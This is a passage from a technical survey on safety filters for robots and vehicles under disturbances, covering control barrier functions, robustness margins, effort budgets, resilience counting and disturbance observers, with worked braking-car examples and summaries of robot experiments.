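*A Control Barrier Perspective on Episodic Learning via Projection-to-State Safety* (Taylor, Singletary and colleagues, 2020) extends the definition to disturbances that enter elsewhere. It measures a disturbance by its effect on ḣ rather than on the whole state. For a car driving towards a wall, a strong crosswind may have little effect on ḣ, while a slower push towards the wall affects it much more. If the disturbance never takes ḣ more than Δ below −αh, h never falls below −Δ/α. This is useful when engineers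 train a model to predict ḣ from data, because halving the model's largest error halves the possible loss. But the controller must still be able to satisfy the filter's condition, which the stopped car cannot do.

Even without actuator limits, the guarantee may hold only up to some disturbance size. Kolathaya and Ames include a maximum disturbance in their definition because h may satisfy the barrier condition only in a region around the safe set. They also note that a guarantee for very large disturbances is less interesting, since it may allow the state to go far into the unsafe region. Some MPC methods limit constraint violations in a similar way, using the stability of the controlled system.

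### Tests on a humanoid robot

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots*, used an ISSf filter on TOCABI, a humanoid about 1.8 m tall that weighs about 100 kg. One controller proposes joint speeds for the task, the filter changes them to avoid collisions, and another controller calculates the motor torques. The filter treats the robot as if

q̇ = u + d,

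where q is the list of joint positions and u the list of commanded speeds. This is the equation of the robot near the line with many more variables. The disturbance is the difference between the commanded and actual speeds, whatever causes it.

In simulation, Lee and colleagues made every part of the robot 20% heavier without changing the controller's model, and commanded hand movements that would pass through the torso. Without a filter, the left hand went more than 5 cm into the torso. An ordinary CBF filter prevented about half of the collisions, regardless of α, and so did a CBF filter that acted on accelerations. The ISSf filter with ε = 10 prevented all of them for values of α up to 30 per second.

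With α at 35 or more, collisions returned because the filter's speed commands became jerky near the limits. In the ISSf formula, a larger α reduces the loss for a given δ. But δ here includes the robot's failure to follow its commands, and jerky commands are harder to follow, so raising α probably increased δ.

The researchers also tested the filter on the real robot, which weighed 102 kg rather than the 96 kg used in its model. A person remotely moved the robot's right hand towards a box. The filter represented the hand and the box as spheres. With ε = 30, the spheres did not overlap in any of four attempts. With ε = 50, they overlapped in all three attempts, by up to 8 cm. The sphere around the box was larger than the box itself, so these figures overstate how far the hand came into the space the box occupied.

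These tests support the prediction that a smaller ε reduces violations. They do not test the loss formula, because the paper reports no value for δ. Lee and colleagues instead recommend starting with small values of α and ε and raising them until the robot performs well enough. The experiments included no deliberate pushes, and the filter sets no limit on joint speeds. A strong shove could require more than the motors can deliver or make the robot fall, and the collision guarantee covers neither case. Lee and colleagues also warn that the robot may lose its balance on uneven or slippery ground.

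### How much more a finished controller can tolerate

A designer may also want to know how far a disturbance can exceed the bound before any loss of safety becomes possible. Ait Si, Girard and Saoud (2026), in *Specification-aware Robustness Margins for Symbolic Controllers*, calculate this for controllers that a computer builds on a finite grid. The construction works as follows:

- The program divides the states into cells and chooses a finite list of actions.
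- For each cell and action, it calculates a region that contains every state the system could reach in one step, including the effect of disturbances within the assumed bound.
- It removes every combination of cell and action that could lead outside the constraint set or into a cell with no remaining action.
- It repeats the removal until nothing changes.

The remaining cells form the certified set, and the controller may use only the remaining actions. This method accounts for actuator limits from the start, because the list contains only actions the actuators can perform.

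The robustness margin of a cell and action is how far the region of possible next states can grow in every direction before it touches the edge of the certified set. For example, if the certified set covers positions from 0 to 10 m and an action leads to a position between 3 and 4 m, the margin is 3 m. Ait Si and colleagues prove that the same controller remains safe forever if the extra perturbation at every state and action is smaller than the margin there.

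The braking car's margin depends strongly on its state. Suppose the controller acts every half second and the bound is 1 m/s². If the car starts 20 m from the wall at 10 m/s and brakes fully for half a second, it is then at least 15.5 m from the wall and moving at no more than 8 m/s. If we ignore the size of the cells, an extra perturbation could add about 2.3 m/s to its speed and take about 2.3 m from its distance, and the car would still be in the certified set. The blow that adds 2 m/s would therefore be harmless there. If the car starts from 12.5 m at the same speed, the worst disturbance within the bound leaves it exactly on the edge of the certified set after half a second, so its margin is zero.

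Ait Si and colleagues also show that their proof no longer applies if the perturbation exceeds the margin for even one cell and action, because at least one step of the construction then gives a different result. The system may still be safe, for example if it never uses that action. In one simulation, however, a perturbation above the margin took the system out of the certified set after two steps.

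The method was tested on a system with the same basic equations as the car. Its position had to stay between 0 and 6, its acceleration was limited to 1 in either direction, and each step lasted half a second. On a grid of 12,800 cells, the largest margin at any state was 1.5, which is three times the change in speed that the controls can produce in one step. An earlier method gave at most 0.047 on the same grid. Across all the grids and action lists compared, the new margins were between 6 and 54 times as large as the earlier method's.

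The earlier method tolerates only perturbations that leave the list of reachable cells unchanged. Its margins tended to shrink as the grid became finer, because even a small shift then changes that list. The new method allows the system to reach different cells if they are also in the certified set. Its largest margin grew from 0.9 on the coarsest grid to 1.5 on the finest.

The comparison uses the largest margin over all states and actions, and the margins in this example range from 0 to 1.5. A designer who expects a steady extra push needs to use the smallest margin among the states the machine will visit. That margin is zero for a car that brakes at the last permitted moment.

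## Designing for brief, large disturbances

A disturbance bound limits the size of a push at each instant but not how long the push lasts. The proof must therefore allow for an adversary that pushes at the limit forever. This models a slope or a steady wind reasonably well, but a sudden shock poorly.

Suppose the braking car may receive a push of 10 m/s² for 0.2 seconds. A bound that covers this push must be at least 10 m/s², twice what the brakes can provide, so it gives no safety guarantee. Yet the push adds only 2 m/s to the car's speed.

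The designer can't ignore the push either. Suppose it arrives just as the car starts braking fully from 10 m/s, 12.5 m from the wall. The car speeds up to 11 m/s and covers 2.1 m during the push. It then has 10.4 m left to brake and hits the wall at √(11² − 2·5·10.4), or about 4.1 m/s. Starting 14.2 m away would have been just enough to avoid the collision. An extra 1.7 m therefore protects the car from this push, even though no distance is safe under a bound large enough to include it.

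### The least effort that causes failure

An effort budget limits the disturbance's total effect over time instead of its size at each instant. The designer first chooses an effort rate ℓ(d), which is zero when there is no disturbance and never negative. The effort spent by time t is

A_t = ∫₀ᵗ ℓ(d_s) ds,

and a budget D allows every disturbance for which A_t stays below D. If the car's effort rate is |d|, the total effort of a forward push is simply the speed it adds. A push of 10 m/s² for 0.2 seconds and one of 20 m/s² for 0.1 seconds both cost 2 m/s.

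So and colleagues base a safety filter on such a budget in *LEAP-CBF*, the paper in which short simulated peaks made the HJ filters fail. They fix a fallback policy and define J(x) as the least total effort a disturbance needs to cause failure in finite time while that policy runs from state x. They call J the Least-Effort Adversarial Potential, or LEAP. It is zero if the system has already failed and infinite if no disturbance can cause failure.

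The safety proof takes only a few steps:

- Suppose J(x) is at least D and the fallback policy runs from x.
- Suppose a disturbance with total effort below D nevertheless causes failure.
- J(x) is the least effort that causes failure, so it can't exceed the effort of this disturbance.
- J(x) would then be below D, which contradicts the first step.

For the car, the fallback policy is full braking. The most effective push is an instant blow, because extra speed does more damage the longer the car travels with it. A blow that raises the speed from v to v + D raises the stopping distance to (v + D)²/10, which reaches the wall when v + D = √(10p). This gives

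J = √(10p) − v.

To check that no other push is cheaper, we can calculate how J changes while the car brakes fully:

J̇ = 5J/√(10p) − d.

The first term is positive as long as J is, so J never falls faster than the push's effort accumulates. Bringing J to zero therefore takes a total effort of at least J's starting value. The same equation shows that J rises whenever the car brakes undisturbed.

At 10 m/s, surviving pushes that total 2 m/s requires a distance of (10 + 2)²/10 = 14.4 m, and surviving pushes that total 5 m/s requires 22.5 m. The certified distance is finite for any finite total, however hard the individual pushes are.

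The value also depends on the fallback policy. If the fallback braked at only 4 m/s², J would be √(8p) − v, which at 14.4 m is about 0.7 m/s instead of 2 m/s.

An effort budget works poorly for steady disturbances. A steady push of 1 m/s² during a stop from 10 m/s adds up to 2.5 m/s. The car needs only 12.5 m to stop under that push, but a budget of 2.5 m/s requires 15.6 m because it also allows the adversary to deliver all 2.5 m/s at once. The total also grows with time, reaching 60 m/s after one minute on a slope of 1 m/s². A designer who expects both slopes and shocks can combine the two limits. If the car must withstand a steady push of up to 1 m/s² and shocks totalling 2 m/s, it slows at 4 m/s² in the worst case and needs 12²/8 = 18 m to stop from 10 m/s.

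The choice of effort rate also matters. So and colleagues also consider quadratic effort, such as ½d², which measures something like energy. Under this measure, a push of 20 m/s² for 0.1 seconds uses 20 units. An adversary with 20 units could instead start with a push of about 5.3 m/s² and let it fade over 4.3 seconds, and the car would then need about 29 m to stop. Because large pushes use up a quadratic budget much faster than moderate ones, a budget that covers a sharp blow also covers longer, moderate pushes that do much more damage. The advantage of quadratic effort is that it gives a filter condition that is linear in the command, which a computer can enforce quickly, in systems where the control and the disturbance enter the equations linearly.

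### Two filters for the same budget

The proof above covers a system that always follows the fallback policy, but a safety filter must also let the task controller work. The switching filter passes on the task controller's commands while J is above D and applies the fallback policy otherwise.

To see why this is safe, suppose the system starts with J at least D and later fails. J is zero at failure, so if J changes continuously, there was a last moment when it equalled D, and the fallback policy was in control from then on. From a state where J equals D, the fallback policy fails only if the disturbance totals at least D, so the disturbance must have exceeded its budget.

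With a budget of 2 m/s and the car moving at 10 m/s, this filter lets the task controller drive freely until the car is 14.4 m from the wall, and then brakes fully. Near that point, it can switch rapidly back and forth between the two controllers. To smooth this out, So and colleagues add an ordinary CBF condition. An adversary can wait without using any of its budget, so the fallback policy never lets J fall while there is no disturbance. This makes J − D a CBF for the system without disturbances. The combined filter still switches to the fallback policy when J drops to D, and keeps the same guarantee.

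The budget-aware filter doesn't need to switch. It keeps track of the effort A that the disturbance has already spent and maintains

J ≥ D − A,

so the disturbance never has enough effort left to cause failure. For the car, this requires

u ≥ 5v/√(10p) − κ(J − D + A),

where κ is a positive constant. At 14.4 m and 10 m/s, with nothing spent, the filter requires 4.2 m/s² of braking rather than the full 5 m/s². This is enough to stop J from falling. If a blow then adds 1 m/s, J drops to 1 m/s, but the disturbance also has only 1 m/s left. The filter now requires 4.6 m/s². The switching filter would brake fully until J was above 2 m/s again.

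The budget-aware filter therefore interferes less, but it has to measure the disturbance. Overestimating A is dangerous because the filter then allows J to fall too far. Sensor noise tends to inflate the estimate, since errors in both directions add to the total of |d|. If the errors average 0.1 m/s² in size, the estimate of A grows by 2 m/s in 20 seconds even with no disturbance. The filter would then treat the whole budget as used up and let the car drive to the last point at which undisturbed brakes could stop it.

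### Tests with a learned value

J has a simple formula for the car, but not for most robots. For those robots, So and colleagues approximate J with reinforcement learning. They train an adversary to cause failure with as little effort as possible, and a fallback policy to increase the effort required. They then train the adversary once more against the finished fallback policy and use the effort it needs as the estimate of J.

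The safety proofs cover the exact J, not this estimate. If the adversary misses the way to cause failure with the least total disturbance, the estimate is too high and the filter intervenes too late. Suppose an adversary for the car learned to use only steady pushes. From 14.4 m at 10 m/s, it would need to push at 1.5 m/s² for 2.9 seconds, a total disturbance of 4.4 m/s, which is more than twice the true value of 2 m/s. Nobody has proved that the training converges to the exact value, as So and colleagues acknowledge, although one round of training was enough in all their experiments.

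They first compared filters on the system with the car's basic equations. Robust HJ filters became safer with larger bounds but also interfered more. The LEAP filter matched the observed safety rate of the safest of them with less interference. Three harder simulations followed, with 200 runs for each combination of filter settings:

- A car with constant speed had to steer around an obstacle while random steering errors, each lasting around half a second, pushed it off course. Among settings that were safe in at least 95% of runs, LEAP reached the goal fastest as the errors grew.
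- A robot with a top speed of 0.6 m/s had to cross 12 m through a crowd of five agents that moved at 0.9 m/s. An adversary could briefly push an agent towards the robot once it came near. LEAP achieved a better balance between avoiding collisions and finishing than the robust HJ filter did with any of the bounds tested. Small bounds gave too little protection, and large ones kept the robot from making progress.
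- Six agents had to swap places while their actuators responded with a delay that was absent in training. LEAP again had the best balance. The robust HJ filter was competitive at moderate delays but became much worse at longer ones.

These are good results for a filter that has no limit on the size of a push. They do not test the theorem, even apart from the learned value, because the steering errors continue throughout a run and their total effort eventually exceeds any fixed budget. A measured safety rate of 95%, from 190 safe runs out of 200, means the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 91% to 98%. Choosing the fastest of 40 settings also favours those that were lucky, although the researchers applied the same selection to every method.

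The hardware test used a four-legged Unitree Go2 and a small Crazyflie drone. The Go2 had 30 seconds to pass through four waypoints while the drone turned towards it at random. During training, the simulated drone had flown straight at constant speed, so each turn was a brief disturbance, which the filter could compensate for only by controlling the Go2. LEAP performed best on safety and on the distance left to the final waypoint, and the robust HJ filter came second. In one encounter, the drone turned into the Go2's path, and the Go2 collided with it under an ordinary HJ filter but avoided it under LEAP.

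### Counting disturbances

Some disturbances, such as a wheel slipping on a wet patch or a motor failing to carry out a command, are easier to count than to measure. In *Synthesizing Optimally Resilient Controllers*, Neider, Weinert and Zimmermann (2017) calculate how many such events a controller can withstand. They use Dallal, Neider and Tabuada's model, called a game with unmodelled intermittent disturbances.

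The game is played on a finite graph whose nodes are the system's possible states. At some states the controller chooses the next move, and at others the environment does. The controller's states also have disturbance edges, which show where the system may end up if a disturbance overrides the chosen move. The model contains no assumption about how often disturbances happen.

The resilience of a state is the number of disturbances needed to defeat the best strategy from that state. If a state has resilience 3, the best strategy can withstand two disturbances but not always three. An optimally resilient controller withstands as many disturbances as possible from every state.

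Neider and colleagues demonstrate the calculation on a graph with ten states. The controller's task there continues for ever, so waiting in one place can also count as failure. Six of the states have finite resilience:

| State | What can happen there | Resilience |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The controller has already lost | 0 |
| 2 | The controller can stay and win, but a disturbance leads to state 1 | 1 |
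| 3 | The environment can force a move to state 2 | 1 |
| 4 | Staying for ever loses, so the controller must move to state 2 | 1 |
| 5 | A disturbance leads to state 3 | 2 |
| 6 | The environment can force a move to state 4 | 1 |

The algorithm first assigns 0 to the states from which the controller loses even without disturbances. It then alternates between two steps. In the first, a state with a disturbance edge to a state of value k receives at most k + 1. This gives state 2 its value. In the second, a state receives the value k if the controller can't win from there without visiting a state of value k or lower. This gives states 3, 4 and 6 their values. The first step then gives state 5 its value, and after that nothing changes.

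The other four states have infinite values. From two of them, the controller wins despite any finite number of disturbances but may lose if disturbances never stop. Neider and colleagues give these states the value ω, the symbol for the first infinite number. The remaining two have the value ω + 1 because the controller wins from them even under infinitely many disturbances. To find these two states, the algorithm lets the opponent use a disturbance edge whenever one is available and checks whether the controller still wins.

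A controller that can survive any finite number of disturbances may not survive infinitely many. Suppose a robot delivers coffee and each disturbance spills one cup. The robot can still complete deliveries after a million spills, but if every cup spills forever, it never delivers any. For a task that consists only of avoiding collisions, there is no such difference. Any collision happens after finitely many disturbances, so a controller that can survive every finite number can also survive infinitely many.

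*Resilient Abstraction-Based Controller Design* (Samuel, Mallik and colleagues, 2020) extends this approach to robots that move continuously. The designer supplies a small set of normal disturbances and a larger set of occasional spikes. On a grid of cells like the one Ait Si and colleagues use, a program builds a graph whose ordinary edges account for every normal disturbance. It adds a disturbance edge wherever a spike could take the robot to a cell that normal disturbances could not. The resulting controller always performs the task under normal disturbances, and it survives as many spikes as possible on this graph.

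In a simulated test of the method, a wheeled robot could reach its target through a narrow passage or a wide one. Normal disturbances changed its velocity by at most 0.05 in each direction, and the two passages were equally safe under them. An ordinary design program chose the narrow passage because it was shorter. The new program chose the wide one, both when spikes could reach 0.5 and when they could reach 2. The robot's states had 16 resilience values with spikes of up to 0.5 but only three with spikes of up to 2, because a few large spikes can push the robot into an obstacle from almost anywhere.

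The added protection increased computing time from 24 minutes to 49 minutes for the larger spikes and to over seven hours for the smaller ones.

In the car example, an effort budget can be converted into a number of survivable blows by assuming a maximum size for each blow. At 20 m and 10 m/s, J is 4.1 m/s, so the car can survive four blows if each adds at most 1 m/s, or two if each adds up to 2 m/s. The count therefore still depends on an assumed bound, and a single spike outside the designer's larger set can cause failure.

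Resilience also doesn't measure how likely failure is. If a robot must repeatedly visit a place where a single disturbance would end its task, a controller that visits every minute has the same resilience as one that visits every hour, but it takes the risk 60 times as often. Samuel and colleagues avoid probabilities because designers often lack the data to estimate them. That is a fair reason for counting disturbances instead, but a designer with good data should use it to choose between equally resilient controllers.

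### When a spent budget is restored

LEAP's safety theorem assumes that the total disturbance effort over the whole run stays within a fixed budget. The disturbances on a machine that works for years will eventually exceed any such budget, so the designer needs to know when the machine can withstand the full budget again.

For the switching filter, the proof supports a stronger guarantee than the theorem, because the proof uses only the effort since J last equalled D. A failure therefore requires an effort of at least D during a single period in which J stays below D. Each time J returns to D, the machine can withstand a full budget again, no matter how many shocks it has already received, but waiting doesn't restore the budget unless the state improves.

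For example, suppose the car is 14.4 m from the wall at 10 m/s, so J is 2 m/s, and an instant blow adds 1.5 m/s to its speed. J falls to 0.5 m/s, and the filter brakes fully. After 1.9 seconds, J is back at 2 m/s, and the car can take a second blow of 1.5 m/s and still stop before the wall. If the second blow comes after only one second, when J is 0.85 m/s, the car hits the wall at 3.2 m/s. The total effort is 3 m/s in both cases.

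Braking can't always restore the budget. J for a stopped car is √(10p), so the car must be at least 40 cm from the wall to withstand another blow of 2 m/s. If the first blow adds 1.9 m/s, the car stops in time but only 24 cm from the wall, where a further blow of about 1.5 m/s would cause a collision. The car has to reverse to restore its full budget.

With the budget-aware filter, the designer can reset A to zero whenever J is at least D, because the theorem then applies again from that state. But this filter isn't designed to raise J after a shock, and it may let the task controller keep J at the reduced level indefinitely. A machine that faces repeated shocks therefore needs an additional rule that brings J back to D.

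The counting approach has the same gap. Under an optimally resilient strategy, moves without disturbances never lower the resilience, and each disturbance lowers a finite value by at most one, but nothing guarantees that the value rises again. Huang, Schewe and colleagues (2012), in *Rapid Recovery for Systems with Scarce Faults*, require this recovery. They define a system as k-resilient if it can survive up to k faults in quick succession and then, given enough time without faults, return to a k-resilient state. Two faults count as being in quick succession if the time between them is too short for this recovery.

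A row of four states shows how the calculation works. State 4 is failure. Each fault moves the system one step towards it, and the controller can move one step back or stay at state 1. To find the states that are 2-resilient, the algorithm starts by treating states 1, 2 and 3 as good, and then repeatedly removes states from which two faults could prevent a return to the good set:

1. State 3 drops out, because one fault leads to failure.
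2. State 2 drops out, because state 3 is no longer good, and a second fault there leads to failure.
3. State 1 remains. Two faults take the system to state 3, and from there the controller can return to state 1.

Without the return requirement, the system could survive one fault from state 2 and two from state 1. The system can meet the requirement and survive two faults any number of times only if it gets back to state 1 after each pair. If the controller could not move back from state 3, the system could survive two faults only once.

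Allowing for recovery can greatly reduce the estimated risk. Huang and colleagues consider an aircraft on a 20-hour flight with one component failure every ten hours on average and a repair time of 36 seconds. If the aircraft can survive only one failure in total, the chance of a second failure during the flight is 59.4%. The chance that another failure occurs before a repair is finished is about 0.2%, which is the relevant risk if the aircraft can survive one failure at a time and repair it.

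This estimate assumes that one failure doesn't make another more likely, but external shocks often come in groups. A car that has just been hit from behind may be in the middle of a pile-up, and gusts usually come on windy days. If the chance of a second failure during the repair were 10% instead of 0.1%, the risk for the flight would rise from 0.2% to about 18%. A designer who relies on recovery between shocks therefore needs data on both their size and the time between them.

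## Estimating the disturbance during operation

The budget-aware filter has to measure the disturbance, but few machines have a sensor for it. A program called a disturbance observer can estimate it from the machine's motion. If a car's brakes should slow it at 3 m/s² but it slows at only 2 m/s², the observer estimates a forward disturbance of 1 m/s². A safety filter that uses this estimate needs to guard only against the estimation error, which may be much smaller than the largest possible disturbance.

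### How a disturbance observer works

The observer that van Wijk, Daş and colleagues (2025), in *Disturbance Observers for Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions*, use keeps a running prediction z of the state. For the car, z is the predicted speed, and the observer repeats three steps:

- It updates the prediction using the braking command u and the current estimate d̂, so that ż = −u + d̂.
- It subtracts the predicted speed from the measured speed v.
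- It multiplies the difference by a gain L to get the new estimate, d̂ = L(v − z).

If the estimate is too low, the car goes faster than predicted, the difference grows, and the estimate rises. Since v̇ = −u + d, the estimate changes at the rate L(d − d̂), so it always moves towards the true disturbance. With L = 10 per second, it reaches 63% of a constant push after 0.1 seconds and 95% after 0.3 seconds.

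The observer must use the command that the brakes actually receive. Otherwise, whenever the safety filter changes a command, the observer would count the change as part of the disturbance.

The filter then assumes that the true disturbance lies within some error radius ρ of the estimate. For the robot near the line, with α = 1 per second, the condition becomes

u ≥ −x − d̂ + ρ.

With ρ = 0.05 m/s, the robot can rest 5 cm from the line under any steady slip its motors can counter. A filter with a fixed bound of 0.8 m/s would keep the undisturbed robot 80 cm away.

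### The error bound

The estimation error e = d − d̂ follows the equation

ė = −Le + ḋ.

Suppose the disturbance never changes faster than ω, so |ḋ| ≤ ω. Solving the equation gives

e(t) = exp(−Lt) e(0) + ∫₀ᵗ exp(−L(t − s)) ḋ(s) ds,

and replacing ḋ with its largest possible size gives

|e(t)| ≤ exp(−Lt) |e(0)| + (ω/L)(1 − exp(−Lt)).

The initial error decays, but an error of at most ω/L remains because the estimate lags behind a changing disturbance. With L = 10 per second and ω = 1 m/s³, this error is at most 0.1 m/s². *AMC26* (2026) derives a similar result for an observer that runs in discrete steps, where the error depends on how much the disturbance changes within one step.

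The long-run error now depends on a bound on how fast the disturbance changes rather than on how large it is. The size still matters at the start, when the observer has no information yet and the error may equal the whole disturbance. The guarantee in *Dynamic Constraint Reconstruction Based Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2026) that a robot arm stays within its joint limits therefore holds only after the observer's error has fallen within its bound.

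The limit on the disturbance's size also matters whenever the filter must look ahead. Suppose the push on the car can reach 3 m/s², so that without an observer it needs 25 m to stop from 10 m/s. The observer estimates a push of 0.5 m/s², with an error of at most 0.1 m/s². If the push stayed at the resulting maximum of 0.6 m/s², 11.4 m would be enough. But the push may grow by 1 m/s² every second while the car brakes, so with the limit of 3 m/s² the car needs 15 m. Without that limit, no distance would be enough, because the push could exceed the braking deceleration before the car stopped.

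### When the disturbance jumps

A sudden jump in the disturbance, however small, breaks the assumption that the disturbance changes at a bounded rate. If the estimate is exact just before the disturbance jumps by 2 m/s², the true error t seconds after the jump is 2·exp(−10t) m/s², which takes about 0.3 seconds to fall to the certified bound of 0.1 m/s².

Rain that weakens the brakes from 5 to 3 m/s² can cause such a jump, because this disturbance appears only when the car brakes. With an estimate of zero and the limits above, the filter would let the car come within 12.5 m of the wall at 10 m/s. If the car first brakes there, the observer detects the weaker braking in a fraction of a second, but the car still hits the wall at 5 m/s. The fixed bound of 3 m/s² would have prevented this collision, because it limits only the disturbance's size and so still holds when the disturbance jumps.

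The designer can add the largest expected jump to the error radius. Allowing for one jump of 2 m/s² raises the required distance from 12.5 m to about 23 m, only 2 m less than without the observer.

A higher gain shortens the lag but amplifies sensor noise. With L = 100 per second, the certified error falls to 0.01 m/s², and the error after the jump drops below that in about 0.05 seconds. However, an error of 0.05 m/s in the measured speed would change the estimate by 5 m/s², as much as the brakes can provide, compared with 0.5 m/s² at L = 10.

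Some newer designs are meant to rely less on the rate bound. *Enhancing Robustness of Control Barrier Function* (2025) replaces the error radius with a term that depends on 1/h and so grows near the edge of the safe set. This helps only if the machine has enough control authority there, and the braking car has no spare authority. *Disturbance rejection control barrier functions* (2025) formulates the problem for disturbances that need not be differentiable and may have no known bound.

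### Observing the effect on the barrier function

In *Robust Safe Control Synthesis with Disturbance Observer-Based Control Barrier Functions*, Daş and Murray (2022) estimate only the disturbance's effect on ḣ. This effect is a single number even for a machine with many state variables, and the designer has only one gain to tune. They assume that the effect changes at a limited rate and that some available command satisfies the filter's condition.

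Their error bound also settles at ω/L, but more slowly than the one derived above, because they prove it indirectly, through an energy-like function. With L = 10 per second, ω = 1 m/s³ and an initial error of 1 m/s², their bound is 0.24 m/s² after 0.3 seconds, while the one above is 0.14 m/s². Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) also note in *Disturbance Compensation for Safe Kinematic Control of Robotic Systems with Closed Architecture* that solving the error equation directly tends to give less cautious bounds.

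Daş and Murray first simulated a car that had to stay at least 1.8 seconds behind another car while a disturbance pushed it back and forth ten times a second. An ordinary CBF filter let the car get too close. An ISSf filter kept the distance, but the car followed its desired speed less closely. The observer-based filter avoided both problems.

This simulation is weak evidence for the error bound, because the printed numbers conflict. The paper sets a limit of 2.22 m/s² on how fast the disturbance's effect on ḣ can change. If the disturbance's printed amplitude is an acceleration, the effect changes at up to 222 m/s². If the amplitude is a force in newtons, as the equations imply, the effect changes at up to 0.13 m/s², and the force would be too weak to noticeably move a 1,650 kg car.

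In another simulation, a Segway drove up a 20-degree slope that its model did not include. The Segway stayed within its tilt limit with the observer and exceeded the limit without it. The slope was constant, which makes it easier for an observer to estimate.

### Observing the disturbance and predicting a retreat

Van Wijk and colleagues handle limited control authority by predicting the system's path under a fallback policy. The filter certifies a state if the predicted path satisfies the constraints and ends in a small set where the fallback policy can keep the system indefinitely. The prediction uses the current disturbance estimate throughout, since the observer can't measure future disturbances. After a time τ, the true disturbance may differ from this estimate by up to the present error bound plus ωτ, so the filter requires a larger clearance for later points on the path.

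The method needs bounds on both the size and the rate of the disturbance, exact knowledge of the state, and a fallback policy that keeps the system in the final set under every disturbance within the size bound. Its guarantee holds with commands that stay within the actuator limits. If the optimiser finds no command that satisfies all the conditions, the fallback policy takes over until the optimiser finds one again.

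Van Wijk and colleagues tested this on a simulated system with the car's basic equations and an acceleration limit of 1 in either direction. The task controller always accelerated towards the boundary. The disturbance, of size 0.08, acted on both position and speed, so it included drift like the reversing lorry's. A filter that ignored disturbances let the system cross the boundary. A filter that always assumed the worst disturbance kept it safe. The observer-based filter also kept it safe and allowed higher speeds. When the disturbance was constant, the uncertainty shrank to zero.

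Another simulation involved a drone whose operator had lost contact with it, so its commanded thrust was zero. The filter kept the drone from hitting the ground despite a constant sideways push of 1 m/s² and a vertical push of up to 0.5 m/s² that repeated about every 21 seconds. None of these tests included a jump in the disturbance.

### An error radius that includes model error

Fikri (2026), in *Robust Safety Filtering for Input-Constrained Underactuated Linear Systems*, separates the disturbance from errors in the model. The observer estimates the disturbance, whose rate of change is at most ω, while the filter uses a known bound w̄ on the size of the model error. The model error also corrupts the estimate, so Fikri computes the error radius from

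ρ̇ = −Lρ + ω + Lκw̄,

where κ measures how strongly the model error looks like a disturbance to the observer. If w̄ is constant, the radius settles at ω/L + κw̄. A higher gain reduces the first term but not the second.

For a machine with one motor, each safety condition sets either a minimum or a maximum for the command, and so do the motor's limits. The feasibility margin is the lowest maximum minus the highest minimum. If it is negative, no command can satisfy every condition and stay within the motor's limits. The guarantee holds only while the margin stays nonnegative, and there is no general proof that it will under Fikri's method. The guarantee also assumes exact measurements of the state.

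The test system was a simulated two-wheeled balancing robot that had to stay within 8 cm of its starting position and tilt by no more than 0.25 radians, about 14 degrees. In the hardest test, a force rose to 7 N, then to 12 N, and disappeared after two seconds. The motor could provide at most 1.18 N·m of torque. Fikri ran this test with 16 combinations of model error, each changing four of the model's coefficients by 0.35%.

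The robot stayed safe in all 16 cases, whereas four other filters, as Fikri adapted them to this robot, failed in every case. But the feasibility margin fell to 0.007 N·m, or 0.6% of the available torque. With exact knowledge of the disturbance and model error at that moment, the margin would have been 0.054 N·m, so allowing for uncertainty used up most of the margin.

Fikri then replaced the linear equations with nonlinear ones without changing the filter. All 16 cases of a gentler test remained safe, but in eight cases of the hard test the filter ran out of valid commands. The nonlinear terms were outside the assumed model error, so the guarantee didn't cover these runs.

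The hard test is called a "temporary step", but the force changed smoothly, with each rise or fall taking roughly 0.2 seconds. Its maximum rate was about 60 N/s, below the 65 N/s the filter assumed. If 12 N appeared instantly, the true error would exceed the long-run error radius (about 0.54 N) for 26 milliseconds. Even after this brief period, a robot with such a small margin may not have enough torque left to recover.

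### Estimating a bound for a walking robot

When a walking robot's feet slip or the ground is uneven, the disturbance can change too irregularly for a designer to justify a bound on how fast it changes. *One Filter to Deploy Them All* (Lin, Peng and Bansal, 2024) instead estimates a bound on the disturbance itself and updates it as the robot walks.

They trained a neural network to predict the HJ value V from the robot's position and heading, a laser scan of its surroundings, and a disturbance bound. The training data came from 1,000 simulated environments with different obstacles and bounds. During operation, the filter estimates the bound as follows:

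- It takes the robot's state two seconds ago and uses the model to predict where the commands since then should have brought it.
- It divides the prediction error by two seconds to get an average disturbance.
- It collects these averages over the past two seconds and discards the most extreme 20%.
- It sets the bound at the mean of the rest plus two standard deviations.

Discarding extreme values keeps the filter from overreacting to noise but delays its response to a real change. Suppose an undisturbed robot steps onto a slippery floor and starts drifting at 0.5 m/s. After one second, the estimated bound is about 0.18 m/s. It takes about two seconds to reach the true value, during which a robot moving at 2 m/s travels 4 m.

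The filter changes the robot's commands when the network's prediction of V falls to 0.49 m, a margin that allows for errors in the network. It looks for the command closest to the task controller's that keeps V from falling under any disturbance within the estimated bound. If the bound is large, there may be no such command, so Lin and colleagues add a slack variable s and require only

V̇ ≥ −s.

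The optimiser minimises the squared change to the command plus 1,000s², where s is the slack in the safety constraint. The slack ensures that the optimiser can always return a command, but when s is positive, V may fall and the guarantee no longer holds. Because the penalty is finite, the optimiser allows a little slack even when a fully safe command exists. For example, if the task controller's command would make V fall by 1 m/s, and each 1 m/s change to the command changes that rate by 1 m/s, the filtered command lets V fall by about 1 mm/s. The half-metre margin can absorb such a small loss, but not a large one that continues.

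Even with no slack, the usual guarantee holds only if the network is accurate and the estimated bound is large enough. When the estimated bound rises, the certified set also shrinks, and the robot may already be outside the smaller set.

Lin and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, with unfamiliar obstacles, loads and friction. They ran 100 trials for each combination of task controller and filter:

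| Task controller | Collisions without a filter | Collisions with the filter but no disturbance estimate | Collisions with the full filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy trained to avoid obstacles | 25% | 35% | 9% |
| Planner that avoids obstacles | 28% | 22% | 0% |
| Planner that heads straight for the goal | 80% | 79% | 8% |

The filter prevented few collisions without the disturbance estimate, and the learned policy had more collisions with this filter than with no filter. With the estimate, the filter prevented most collisions, but the robots moved more slowly. The learned policy's average speed in successful runs fell from 2.1 to 1.2 m/s.

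The researchers also ran a real Go1 through a maze, with five task controllers and ten runs each. On a normal floor, the robot completed 47 of 50 runs with the filter and collided once. When they placed an oil-soaked tarpaulin just before the first obstacle, the robot completed 40 runs with the filter and collided nine times. Without the filter, it completed 19 runs on the normal floor and two with the tarpaulin.

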